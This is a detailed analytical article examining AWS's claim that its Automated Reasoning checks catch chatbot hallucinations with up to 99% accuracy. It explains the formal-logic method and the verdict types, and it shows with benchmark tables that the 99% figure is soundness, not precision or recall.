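# AWS's claim that Automated Reasoning checks catch AI hallucinations with up to 99% accuracy

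## What AWS claims and how the checks work

Automated Reasoning checks are a safeguard that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, offers to companies whose products run on large language models. They are part of Guardrails, a set of filters and tests in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for building such products. The checks look for hallucinations, which are plausible statements by a language model that are false or unsupported. For example, an airline's chatbot might tell a passenger that she can have a refund when the airline's rules do not allow one. The checks use formal logic to try to prove that the chatbot's answer follows from the airline's written rules. They can detect only hallucinations that relate to the rules the company has supplied.

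### The claim, from 2024 to 2026

AWS announced a preview of the checks on December 3, 2024, without giving an accuracy percentage. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), the tools use mathematics to "definitively verify" that an answer complies with rules experts have written, and "are not guessing or predicting accuracy".

AWS introduced the figure with the general release in August 2025, using two different wordings. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the release notice of August 6, claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" (large language models). AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), on the company's News Blog, claims "up to 99% verification accuracy". These may be different quantities, since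 the first could mean the share of correct answers that the checks recognise and the second the share of all verdicts that are right. AWS published neither a test set nor a formula with either phrase, and "up to" makes the figure a maximum. Both texts also offer "provable assurance", which keeps the preview's language of certainty alongside a figure that allows for error.

AWS has since repeated the wording of the release notice almost unchanged in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (November 21, 2025), *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (February 23, 2026) and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 16, 2026). A week after the Sydney notice, AWS announced tools for improving a customer's formal rules in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy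 refinement workflows* (2026). That notice has no percentage, and in it AWS says the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the rules.

The fullest technical account is *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, who built the system. They call the checks ARc and report a "soundness" above 99%, the closest published counterpart to the advertised figure. "Neurosymbolic" means that the system combines neural networks, here language models, with symbolic logic. The language models read and translate the text, and a logic program then does the proving.

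### Formal logic and the solver

Formal logic is a notation in which each statement has one exact meaning, so that a computer can work out what follows from what without any knowledge of the subject. The user guide, in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, has this example of a rule about parental leave:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The operators come before the terms they apply to, and the arrow stands for "if ... then". The rule means that if an employee works full time and has served more than 12 months, then the employee is eligible. The names in the rule are variables. A variable can be true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list, such as a list of leave types.

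An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that takes a set of such statements, including arithmetic ones, and determines whether they can all be true together. If they can, it produces values for the variables that make them true; if they cannot, it establishes that no such values exist, which makes it possible to prove a claim. Suppose a full-time employee has 18 months of service. To test whether she must be eligible, one gives the solver the rule, the two facts about her, and the opposite of the claim, that she is not eligible. No values satisfy all of these, so the claim must be true whenever the rule and the facts are. AWS's documentation defines a valid claim in this way.

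### Before any question: building the policy model

A company first uploads a source document, such as a refund policy or staff handbook. The system turns the document into a policy model, which AWS calls an "Automated Reasoning policy." It contains typed variables, a plain-English description of each variable, and logical rules. Using a language model to translate ordinary language into formal logic is called autoformalization.

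As An and colleagues describe it, the system first splits the document into short passages, because language models reason less well over long, cluttered texts. A language model then picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express and writes variables and rules for them. If the model produces malformed code, the system returns the code with the error message and the model tries again. To combine the results from different passages, the system compares the variables using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. It merges variables that have different names but the same meaning, and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. In one trial by An and colleagues, a 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

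People who know the rules can then review the result, but this step is optional. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Fixed templates translate the rules back into structured English for reviewers, which avoids errors that a language model could introduce. Reviewers can also write test questions with expected verdicts, or have the solver generate scenarios that the rules permit and then judge whether each makes sense. AWS also provides a "fidelity report", which scores from 0 to 1 how much of the source document the policy model covers and how faithfully, and links each rule to the sentences that support it.

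AWS calls the descriptions of the variables the most important single factor in translation accuracy. For example, if `tenureMonths` has the description "How long the employee has worked", the model may mistranslate a user's "2 years" because it has no instruction to convert years to months.

### From an answer to a verdict

When a user asks a question, the chatbot drafts an answer, and the application sends both to the checks. Language models translate them into premises, which are facts assumed in the question or answer, and a claim, which is the statement to be checked. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the claim `isEntryAllowed`. A longer answer may contain several claims, each with its own premises.

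Because a language model can mistranslate, the system uses redundant translation: several models, three by default, translate the same text independently. The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so that two differently written formulas count as agreeing if they are logically equivalent. For a premise *P* and claim *C*, the confidence score is

confidence = (number of translations that entail "if *P* then *C*" and do not contradict *P*) / (number of all translations)

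The second condition excludes trivial agreement, since a translation that rules out *P* altogether would entail "if *P* then anything". If three models produce the same pair, its confidence score is 1. If one reads the answer as "entry allowed" and the other two as "entry not allowed", the two competing pairs score 1/3 and 2/3. Neither meets the default threshold of three out of three, so neither can proceed. A company can lower the threshold to get more verdicts, at a higher risk of wrong ones. Three models may also agree on a misreading, so a score of 1 shows only that they agree, not that the translation is correct.

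Once a translation passes, the solver tests it against the policy model, *M*, and gives one of four verdicts. The solver's feedback follows the order in the table.

| Verdict | Logical condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| IMPOSSIBLE | *M* entails not-*P* | The premises cannot be true under the rules |
| INVALID | *M* and *P* together entail not-*C* | The claim must be false |
| VALID | *M* and *P* together entail *C* | The claim must be true |
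| SATISFIABLE | *M* and *P* entail neither *C* nor not-*C* | The claim may be true or false |

The check for IMPOSSIBLE has to come first because anything follows from a contradiction. If the premises contradict the rules, both the claim and its opposite are provable, so a verdict of VALID would be worthless. A result of IMPOSSIBLE can mean that a user claims to work both full time and part time, or that the policy model's own rules conflict.

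SATISFIABLE usually means that an answer has left something out. In an example from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the rules require a year of service and a form, and the chatbot tells an employee of two years that she qualifies, without mentioning the form. AWS illustrates INVALID with the rule "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and an answer that grants leave after three months. Read strictly as an if-then statement, that rule doesn't cover people with less than a year of service, so the verdict would be SATISFIABLE. For the verdict to be INVALID, the policy model must also contain the converse, that nobody with less than a year qualifies. Most English speakers infer this from the sentence, but the solver uses only what the translation put in the model.

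Sometimes the system returns no verdict on the claim. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means that the models' translations differed too much to meet the threshold. This might happen with "Can they take leave?" when nothing shows who "they" are. The company then receives the competing interpretations and a scenario in which they differ. NO_TRANSLATIONS means that some or all of the text doesn't correspond to any of the policy model's variables. A question about the weather, checked against a policy model on staff benefits, would produce this result. TOO_COMPLEX means that the text or its translation exceeds the system's processing limits. When one answer produces several findings, AWS advises companies to use the worst one, and it ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as worse than IMPOSSIBLE and INVALID.

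### A worked example: the price of a park ticket

An and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a flat $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credit, which they buy in blocks of five at $0.60 per dollar of credit. Using credit caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that it is not.

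The obvious calculation supports the chatbot's answer. The low-season price is $37.50. The senior discount lowers it to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75, which leaves the visitor 35 cents short.

The visitor can stay within budget by buying $15 of credit for $9, even though buying credit shrinks the discount. The price is $28.125 after a 25% discount, and $38.125 with the fee. The visitor covers $15 of this with credit and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. Including the $9 spent on credit, the total is $32.125, or $35.3375 with tax, which leaves about six cents to spare. No other amount of credit works, because $10 of credit saves too little and $20 would exceed half the admission fee.

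All three translating models in the example produced the same premises and claim, so the confidence score was 1. The solver returned SATISFIABLE and gave two scenarios: the visitor buys three blocks of credit and gets in, or she buys none and doesn't get in. It returned this verdict because the question doesn't say whether she buys credit, which is an unknown in the policy model. A human reader might be harsher and call the chatbot wrong, since the visitor can get into the park.

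The authors gave the same problem to two of Anthropic's language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked each to judge the chatbot's answer. Both said it was valid. Each worked out the $35.75 correctly, noted that credit would cap the discount at 25%, and dismissed that option without doing the calculation. This is one problem, chosen by the system's makers, and by late 2026 both models were well behind the best available, so the result shows a kind of mistake but doesn't show how often models make it.

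The result in this example also depends on how the tax clause is read. An and colleagues apply the 10% to the money the visitor spends, including the $9 for credit. If the park taxed the full admission fee of $38.125 instead, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. "Final expense" could mean either amount. The policy model encodes one meaning before the solver runs, and the solver's proof holds for that meaning.

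### What happens after the verdict

The checks work "in detect mode only", according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*. They return findings but don't block wrong answers, so the software of the company using them has to decide what to do. AWS recommends showing the user a VALID answer and sending an INVALID one back to the language model for a rewrite, along with the rules it broke. The checks then examine the new version, and the loop repeats up to a fixed limit, typically two to five rounds. If a translation is ambiguous, AWS recommends asking the user what they meant.

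A company can also fail to run the checks without noticing. If its software sends plain text through Converse, one of Bedrock's standard interfaces, without the tags that mark content for checking, the request succeeds without an error but the checks do not run. The company can detect this by looking at a usage counter, which will read zero.

AWS now has a separate service, Greenlight, that enforces rules by itself. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it governs AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other software. Greenlight tests each call against rules that the company has approved and blocks any call that breaks them. It runs outside the agent's program, where the agent cannot alter or bypass it. The service has been available in preview since the start of December 2026.

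## The case AWS makes and the case sceptics make

### Proof instead of a second opinion

Companies that check a chatbot's answers often use a second language model to do it. AWS argues against this practice in a post on its Machine Learning Blog, reproduced in full in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*. It objects that one probabilistic system can't give a formal guarantee about another. Both models work by predicting likely text, so they can make the same mistake. In the park example, both Claude models accepted the wrong answer for the same reason.

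Making the judge more consistent would not solve this. Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may then repeat the same confident error every time. The paper, written entirely by AWS employees, says the checks give customers a verdict backed by a proof that people can inspect.

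They illustrate this with a mortgage lender. A chatbot says that a customer who puts $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. The lender's policy model contains this rule:

`(=> (< downPaymentPercentage 20.0) (not (= mortgageType CONVENTIONAL)))`

Under this rule, a mortgage with a down payment below 20% cannot be conventional. The solver calculates a down payment of 8.57%, returns INVALID and identifies the rule the answer broke. An auditor can repeat the division, read the rule and run the same formulas through another solver. A model judge can also give reasons, but nothing guarantees that its verdict follows from them.

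The argument is strong for the proving step but weaker for the checks as a whole, because language models still translate the lender's document and the chatbot's answer. Translating is a narrower job than judging, and people can read the output. Buliani and colleagues accept the weakness, and say AWS claims "up to" 99% rather than certainty because language models do the translation.

### The price of a wrong approval

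AWS's case also depends on the cost of mistakes. PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations* describes how an Air Canada chatbot told a traveller that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a partial refund under the bereavement policy later. The airline refused the refund, and the traveller sued and won. In health care the sums can be much larger. Buliani and colleagues put the maximum penalty for one category of violation under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, at $2,067,813 a year.

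Having a person review an answer is cheap by comparison. Buliani and colleagues assume that a reviewer costs $40 an hour and checks 50 answers in that time, or 80 cents an answer. Suppose a review costs *r*, a wrong approval costs *L*, and the reviewer always catches the error. Approving an answer without review then makes sense only if its probability of being wrong is below *r*/*L*. If a wrong approval costs $800, the limit is one in a thousand, and a company does well to use a checker that seldom approves anything but is almost never wrong when it does. Buliani and colleagues accordingly treat the system's ability to decline to decide as a merit. If a wrong approval costs only $8, the limit rises to one in ten, and a less accurate checker that approves more answers could be the better choice.

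The same authors compare the running costs for a startup with 100,000 customer conversations a month. Human review of every conversation would cost $80,000, and the checks would cost $13.60 for one policy model. This comparison understates the cost of using the checks, because it leaves out the work of vetting the rules and dealing with answers that the checks don't approve. If people had to review a tenth of the answers, that alone would cost $8,000 a month. The saving therefore depends heavily on how many correct answers the checks can approve.

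### Rules that a company vets once

Byron Cook founded AWS's Automated Reasoning Group more than a decade ago and is a professor at University College London, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The Great Security Update*, Cook addresses an obvious objection to the checks, which is that AWS uses generative AI to write the rules that are supposed to catch generative AI's mistakes.

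Cook replies that people can correct the rules before any customer relies on them, by reviewing scenarios the system generates. Reviewers don't need to know logic. If a result looks wrong, they explain why in ordinary language and the model revises the rules. Cook compares this to the older practice of pairing a specialist in formal methods with an expert in, say, railway switching, who would go through examples together until they found no more problems. The company can then use the same rules for every answer, so each correction applies to all later checks, whereas a model judge has to interpret the policy afresh each time.

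Nobody can vet the translation of each new answer in this way, because a customer is waiting. The system relies instead on agreement between several translations, which Cook says is "why we're 99%, not 100%."

Cook can also point to AWS's long record with automated reasoning, which the company already uses to analyse the policies that control access to its customers' data. The program that applies those policies runs more than a billion times a second, and Cook's teams have proved it correct with respect to AWS's definition of the policy language. This is good evidence that AWS can build reliable solvers and proofs. It is much weaker evidence for the checks, because access policies, unlike staff handbooks, are written in a formal language from the start. Cook likens the US Family and Medical Leave Act to an access policy, but says in the same interview that the Act is harder to put into logic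 than a requirement such as "all data at rest is encrypted", because it covers so much more. Cook says even that short requirement took several rounds of refinement, in which the engineers had to settle what counts as encryption, what counts as "at rest", and whether data that circulates endlessly through a network is at rest.

### The customer results

AWS supports its case with results from customers. The blog post containing them is dated April 16, 2026, according to AWS News' summary of the same title (2026). All the figures are AWS's own.

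One customer, Amazon Logistics, is another part of Amazon. Its engineers review proposals for electric vehicle charging points at delivery stations. Each review used to take an expert about eight hours of comparing technical details with regulations and internal standards, and now takes minutes. Claude extracts the details from each proposal, and the checks test them against the rules. In a separate case study, AWS describes the checks as the core of the new review tool and says that experts remain at the centre of every decision.

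The carmaker Lucid Motors cut the time for a financial forecast from weeks to less than a minute, working with AWS and the consultancy PwC. AWS News attributes the gain to "Automated Reasoning validation", but the full post doesn't support that. Machine learning agents produce the forecasts, and the checks then test whether the results follow the company's financial rules, so adding them cannot have made the forecasting faster.

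The third result comes from First Education & Technology Group, which runs an AI learning system for schools. PwC turned a school safety framework into ten logical rules, and the system tests every response against them before a student sees it. AWS reports up to 80% less effort in setting up rules, 50% less ongoing compliance work, and response times of 1.5 seconds, down from 8 to 13 seconds.

These results are savings of time and labour. AWS doesn't report how many wrong answers the checks caught or missed at any of the three organisations. The results suggest that the checks can be useful as part of a larger system, but they don't show whether the 99% figure is right.

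### A tool for narrow domains

The first sceptics spoke at the launch of the preview in December 2024, before AWS had published any percentage. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said on stage that Bedrock could check whether "the factual statements made by models are accurate". Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, said in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* that the checks could be very useful where a company knows its rules, but were no "generic silver bullet" against hallucinations.

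AWS's documentation supports van der Putten's point, since it limits the checks to what a policy model covers. The objection applies more to AWS's advertising than to the product. A customer who reads that the checks "minimize AI hallucinations" could easily expect them to catch an invented court case or a wrong date, but checks based on a refund policy can't detect either.

Van der Putten also wondered why a company wouldn't simply give the chatbot the rules, for instance by having it look up the relevant passages before it answers. He suggested that some companies want a separate layer of control or audit. Another reason is that a model can be given the rules and still misapply them, as happened with the park tickets.

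Leonid Feinberg, co-founder and chief executive of Verax AI, was more dismissive. He told ITPro that Guardrails AI and Nvidia's NeMo had already made similar moves, that such tools had limited effect, and that language models were too unpredictable for "such simple tools" to fix. But the checks examine each answer after the chatbot has drafted it, so they can work well even if the chatbot is unpredictable. Feinberg's point is stronger when applied to the translating models, because their unpredictability does affect the verdict.

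### A consistent rulebook can still be wrong

Two later objections are more fundamental, although both are to a different product, AWS Greenlight. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight blocks agents' actions that break a company's rules and also looks for gaps and conflicts in those rules, including combinations of access that could allow an unintended action.

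André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, objects that one can never be sure informal English has been translated into the right formula, and that the specification may itself be wrong. In the mortgage example, the lender's document might allow smaller down payments for customers who take out mortgage insurance. If the translation dropped that exception, the solver would reject a correct answer and supply a valid proof. The same would happen if the translation were accurate but the document were out of date, and then comparing the formula with the document would not reveal the error.

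Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, also argues in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent with itself but not that it is the right rulebook. Many companies keep their real policies in binders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody has written down. A refund rule with a limit of 30 days instead of 60 contradicts nothing, so a solver would not flag it. Dickson still considers Greenlight's examination of rules before they reach an agent real progress.

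Both objections also apply to the checks, because a language model drafts their formal rules from ordinary language and every proof is relative to those rules. The checks are more exposed than Greenlight in one respect, because they have to translate the chatbot's answer as well as the rules. That answer is free text, whereas an agent's tool call is a structured request with named fields and values, which, as Dickson notes, suits logic well.

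Dickson's remarks about false inputs also apply to AWS's checks. Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so its proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". AWS's checks similarly treat facts in a user's question as premises. An employee who mistakenly says that she works full time can receive a VALID answer about her leave that doesn't apply to her.

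Some rules may be impossible to translate. Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Info-Tech says in the same CBINEWS report that a finance department can set an exact cap on refunds, but that a person must interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Bellamkonda adds that security, legal and finance staff must first agree on what the rules are.

AWS's answer to these problems is vetting. Asked whether getting the specification right is the biggest weakness of formal verification, Cook replied that it is "by far" the hardest part. Cook and the sceptics therefore agree that the main danger is a wrong specification. They differ in how much they trust a reviewer who works through examples. Such a reviewer can miss an exception that none of the examples covers.

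### True statements that mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), writing about automated fact-checking, argue that a logically sound statement can still mislead, because people infer more from a sentence than strictly follows from it. This problem would remain even if a logician would accept every translation.

The same thing can happen with a company's rules. Suppose an airline's rules entitle a passenger to a voucher but never to cash, and the chatbot tells her, "You will receive a refund or a voucher." In logic, "*A* or *B*" is true whenever *B* is true, so the claim follows from the rules and the verdict is VALID, but the passenger will reasonably believe she may get her money back. Or suppose an employee has a right to 12 weeks of leave and the chatbot says she can take one week. If the translation is `leaveWeeks >= 1`, the verdict is VALID, though she may think one week is all she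 has.

Translating the claim as `leaveWeeks = 1` would catch the second error, because the claim would then contradict the rules and the verdict would be INVALID. Part of the problem, then, is deciding how much of a sentence's implied meaning to include in the formula. The check lets misleading answers through if the formula includes too little, and rejects harmless ones if it includes too much. If the translating models make different choices, the company gets no verdict.

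The argument is probably weaker for rule-checking than for fact-checking. A politician may choose words to mislead, and a fact-checker has to judge the impression those words leave on the public. A customer who asks whether she qualifies for a refund usually wants a yes or a no, and such an answer is less likely to leave a false impression. The risk is greater in answers about amounts, options and exceptions, which are common in the insurance and benefits work AWS recommends the checks for.

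### Where the two sides part

None of these critics disputes that a solver can prove what follows from a set of formulas, and AWS accepts that the checks cover only a company's rules. The disagreements are over what the 99% measures and how far anyone can trust the translation of rules and answers into logic, on which every proof depends. Buliani and colleagues explain the 99% as the share of VALID verdicts that were correct in a benchmark test, while An and colleagues report a "soundness" figure based on wrong approvals as a share of all answers checked, including those the system never approved.

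## What the 99 percent figure measures

### Where the figure comes from

AWS's release notices and its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, give the figure without naming a test. Buliani and colleagues, in explaining the figure, cite the benchmark ConditionalQA, a question-answering dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, and refer readers to a paper for the method. That paper is almost certainly the one by An and colleagues, which reports a test on the same dataset and also has Stefano Buliani as an author.

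Buliani and colleagues say that more than 99% of VALID verdicts are right. That share is called precision, but An and colleagues report a precision of 94.4%. The figure above 99% in their paper is soundness. The earlier version of the paper, which they submitted on November 12, 2025, three months after AWS began advertising the 99% figure, reports a soundness of 99.2% and a precision of 92.6%.

The confusion may have started in that earlier version, where Sam Bayless and colleagues describe soundness as "the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid". That describes precision, but the formula they give is for something else. The revised paper has the same formula with a better description.

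### Soundness and precision

A false positive is an answer that should not pass but is marked VALID. The two measures divide by different totals:

soundness = 1 − (false positives / all answers checked)

precision = correct VALID verdicts / all VALID verdicts

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 answers and marks ten of them VALID, five wrongly. Its soundness is 99.5% because it wrongly approved only five of the 1,000 answers, but its precision is 50% because half of its VALID verdicts were wrong.

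An and colleagues say they chose soundness because of feedback from customers, companies whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day. These companies want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That figure is useful to an operator because it gives the number of wrong approvals to expect each month. But a passenger or an auditor looking at one VALID verdict needs to know how likely that verdict is to be right, and only precision measures that.

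### The test

Many answers in ConditionalQA are correct only under stated conditions, which makes the dataset a good match for company rules. An and colleagues started from 391 questions about 59 documents. People had supplied a correct answer with its conditions for 377 of the questions and marked the other 14 as unanswerable from the document.

The researchers then made bad answers by mechanically altering good ones. They produced 112 INVALID answers by negating the claim, 56 SATISFIABLE answers by removing a necessary condition, and four IMPOSSIBLE answers by merging contradictory conditions. The resulting benchmark, ConditionalQA-logic, has 563 question-answer pairs: 377 that should pass and 186 that should not.

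The system built its policy models automatically, and nobody vetted them. Each pair was run three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, because language models can respond differently to the same text. The score depended only on whether the verdict was VALID, so a bad answer returned as TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS counted as a success, although the solver had proved nothing about it.

| | Marked VALID | Not marked VALID | Total |
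|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Bad answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

The main measures follow from these counts:

- soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- precision = 169/179 = 94.4%
- recall, the share of correct answers marked VALID = 169/1,131 = 14.9%
- accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right = (169 + 548)/1,689, or about 42%

High soundness is easy to get on this test. A checker that never returns VALID produces no false positives and scores 100%. A checker that approved 179 answers at random would pass about 59 bad ones and still score 96.5%. Even a checker that approved everything would score 67%, because only a third of the answers are bad. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", so they also report recall.

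AWS's advertising omits the recall. In its August 2025 release notice, AWS promises up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses", but in this test the checks detected 15% of them. On the product page, AWS says that the checks identify correct responses "with up to 99% accuracy" and, in the next line, that Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful content. Because the 88% is the share of harmful items that the filters catch, a reader would naturally take the 99% as the share of correct responses that the checks recognise, and would overestimate that share by a factor of more than six.

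The checks withheld a VALID verdict from 98% of the bad answers, but also from 85% of the correct ones, so the lack of a VALID verdict is little reason to suspect an answer. Bad answers made up 36% of the answers without a VALID verdict, compared with 33% of the whole test. A VALID verdict is far more informative, since only 5.6% of the answers that received one were bad. On this evidence, the checks are better at confirming a minority of correct answers than at identifying wrong ones. An INVALID verdict may be stronger evidence of an error, because it means the solver refuted the claim, but An and colleagues don't report how often INVALID verdicts were right on the benchmark.

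### The same checks with a better or worse chatbot

Both soundness and precision depend on how many bad answers the chatbot produces. Let *q* be the share of answers that are bad, *f* the share of bad answers marked VALID (10/558, or 1.8%) and *r* the recall (14.9%). Then

soundness = 1 − *q f*

precision = (1 − *q*) *r* / ((1 − *q*) *r* + *q f*)

| Share of answers that are bad | Soundness | Precision |
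|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 33% (the benchmark) | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 60% | 98.9% | 84.8% |

Soundness hardly changes, while the share of VALID verdicts that are wrong rises from about one in 75 to more than one in seven. Precision would pass 99% only if fewer than about 8% of the chatbot's answers were bad. Buliani and colleagues' explanation could therefore hold for a company with a good chatbot, but it doesn't hold for the benchmark they cite. This calculation assumes that *f* and *r* stay the same, which is doubtful because a better chatbot's remaining mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch.

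The benchmark is also small for distinguishing 99% from 99.4%. The three runs of each pair are not independent, and the ten false positives could have come from as few as four pairs. If the checks had wrongly approved three more pairs in every run, soundness would have fallen to 98.9%, below AWS's 99% target.

### Comparison with model judges and LINC

An and colleagues also tested several other methods on the same answers, including language models as judges. In the table, the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, used either once with extra reasoning time or as a panel of three that must agree. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses from a model and looks for inconsistencies between them. LINC, an academic system, also translates text into logic and uses a program to prove the results, but it takes several translations from a single model and decides by a vote among the resulting verdicts.

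| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |
| The checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| The checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| The checks without redundant translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Panel of three judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| One judge with extra reasoning time | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |
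| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 118 |

Only LINC and the checks reach the 99% target. LINC has better soundness and precision, so AWS can't argue for the checks on soundness alone. But LINC failed to translate the text at all in 696 of the 1,689 cases, against five for the checks, and it recognised fewer than half as many correct answers as the checks did. These two results make a clear case for the checks over LINC as a product.

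Most of the checks' gain in accuracy over the panel of judges came from requiring three translations to agree. Without this redundant translation, the checks perform almost exactly like the judges, so translating into logic and proving the result gave no visible advantage in accuracy on their own.

Much of that gain comes from approving fewer answers. The agreement requirement cut the number of VALID verdicts from 344 to 179. Discarding the same number at random would have reduced the false positives from 27 to about 14, for a soundness of 99.2%. The agreement requirement did somewhat better, leaving ten. Keeping a random 179 of the judge panel's 396 approvals would also leave about 14 false positives, with a soundness of 99.2% and a recall of 14.6%. That would meet AWS's target and come close to the checks on both measures, but unlike the checks, it would not supply a proof that an auditor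 could inspect.

Results from the earlier version of the paper support the same conclusion. On its benchmark of 522 pairs, redundant translation raised soundness from 98.6% to 99.2% but lowered precision from 93.8% to 92.6%, because it discarded a larger share of the correct approvals than of the wrong ones. Bayless and colleagues also gave the panel of judges the formal rules instead of the original document. The panel's soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9% and its precision from 92.1% to 93.5%, slightly above the precision of the checks. Its recall was 24.7%, compared with 15.6% for the checks. Some of the benefit of a policy model may therefore come from having the rules set out clearly, whether or not a solver then uses them.

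All these judges were 2025 models, and the choice of model affects the results. A single judge scored 94.8% for soundness with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the earlier version and 97.9% with Sonnet 4.5 in the revised one, but its recall fell from 53.5% to 35.4%. Much stronger models were available by late 2026. They would probably be better judges, but An and colleagues expect stronger models to be better translators too, so these results don't show how the two approaches compare today.

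### Whether feedback turns bad answers into good ones

AWS's main remedy for low recall is to have a language model revise the answers that don't pass. This should work well for SATISFIABLE answers, where the feedback shows what is missing. In the park example, the chatbot could change "No, $35.40 is not enough" to say that $35.40 is enough if the visitor buys $15 of credit.

An and colleagues tested this on customer policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the policy models. The share of VALID answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Success within five rounds depended heavily on the starting verdict:

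| Starting verdict | Share that became VALID |
|---|---|
| INVALID | 83.3% |
| SATISFIABLE | 68.8% |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | 40.0% |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | 24.6% |
| IMPOSSIBLE | 0% |

Rewriting the answer helped less when the translation had failed, because the fault was often in the policy model. The model might lack a variable the answer needed, or have two variables with overlapping meanings.

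A rise in VALID verdicts does not show that errors fell. The checks themselves were the measure of whether revised answers had improved, and each time a model rewrites a failed answer, a wrong answer has another chance to pass. Finding out whether errors fell would require grading the revised answers independently.

A second experiment came closer to this. It used the 522 pairs of the earlier benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 doing the rewriting. Over ten rounds, the share of VALID answers rose from 10.5% (55 answers) to 23.6% (123 answers). Two other methods then graded the final answers. Against the panel of judges, the checks had a soundness of 89.9% and a recall of 33.3%. Against a judge from FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a response keeps to its source document, they had a soundness of 93.9% and a recall of 72.2%. The formula for soundness implies that the panel rejected about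 53 of the 123 answers the checks had approved, and the FACTS Grounding judge about 32.

Neither judge is a reliable standard, so these disagreements are weak evidence against the checks. The panel had recognised only 29% of correct answers on the same benchmark, so it would have rejected many good revisions too. Better evidence comes from the 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable, for which any approval is a mistake. After revision, the checks approved an answer to one of these questions, the panel approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14. This result favours the checks, though 14 questions are too few to give a reliable error rate.

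### Deferral and its cost

An and colleagues accept that recall is low but argue that this means "more deferrals, not more failures", because an answer that isn't marked VALID can be revised or passed to a human agent.

The reply is sound on safety, but someone still has to review the deferred answers. The startup has 100,000 conversations a month and pays a reviewer 80 cents an answer. If 10% of its chatbot's answers were bad and the checks performed as they did on the benchmark, they would approve about 13,600 answers. Reviewing the rest would cost about $69,000 a month, compared with $80,000 for reviewing everything. If revision raised the share of VALID answers to 46%, as it did for the six businesses, the cost of review would fall to about $43,000. That would be a substantial saving, but the $13.60 service would not come close to replacing human review.

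Revision also takes time. An and colleagues report that one check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so an initial check and three rounds of revision would take 20 to 60 seconds, not counting the rewriting. A customer in a live chat might not wait that long. Relaxing the agreement requirement to two of three translations raised recall by two percentage points, so it would help only a little.

### Altered answers and a private dataset

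Almost all the bad answers in the benchmark are correct answers that An and colleagues changed by a fixed procedure. They say that these altered answers "may not fully capture" the errors that language models really make, and they leave a test on real errors to future work. A chatbot might misread a date, apply one customer group's rule to another, or add a plausible exception that the document doesn't contain. The benchmark doesn't show whether the checks do better or worse on such mistakes than on negated claims.

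ConditionalQA is public, but AWS has not released its extended version, so other researchers can't rerun the test on the same pairs or examine the answers that the checks wrongly approved.

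## Whether rules and answers are translated correctly

The solver's proof doesn't show that the rules and the answer were translated into logic correctly, and AWS acknowledges in its user guide that the translation of an answer "may contain errors".

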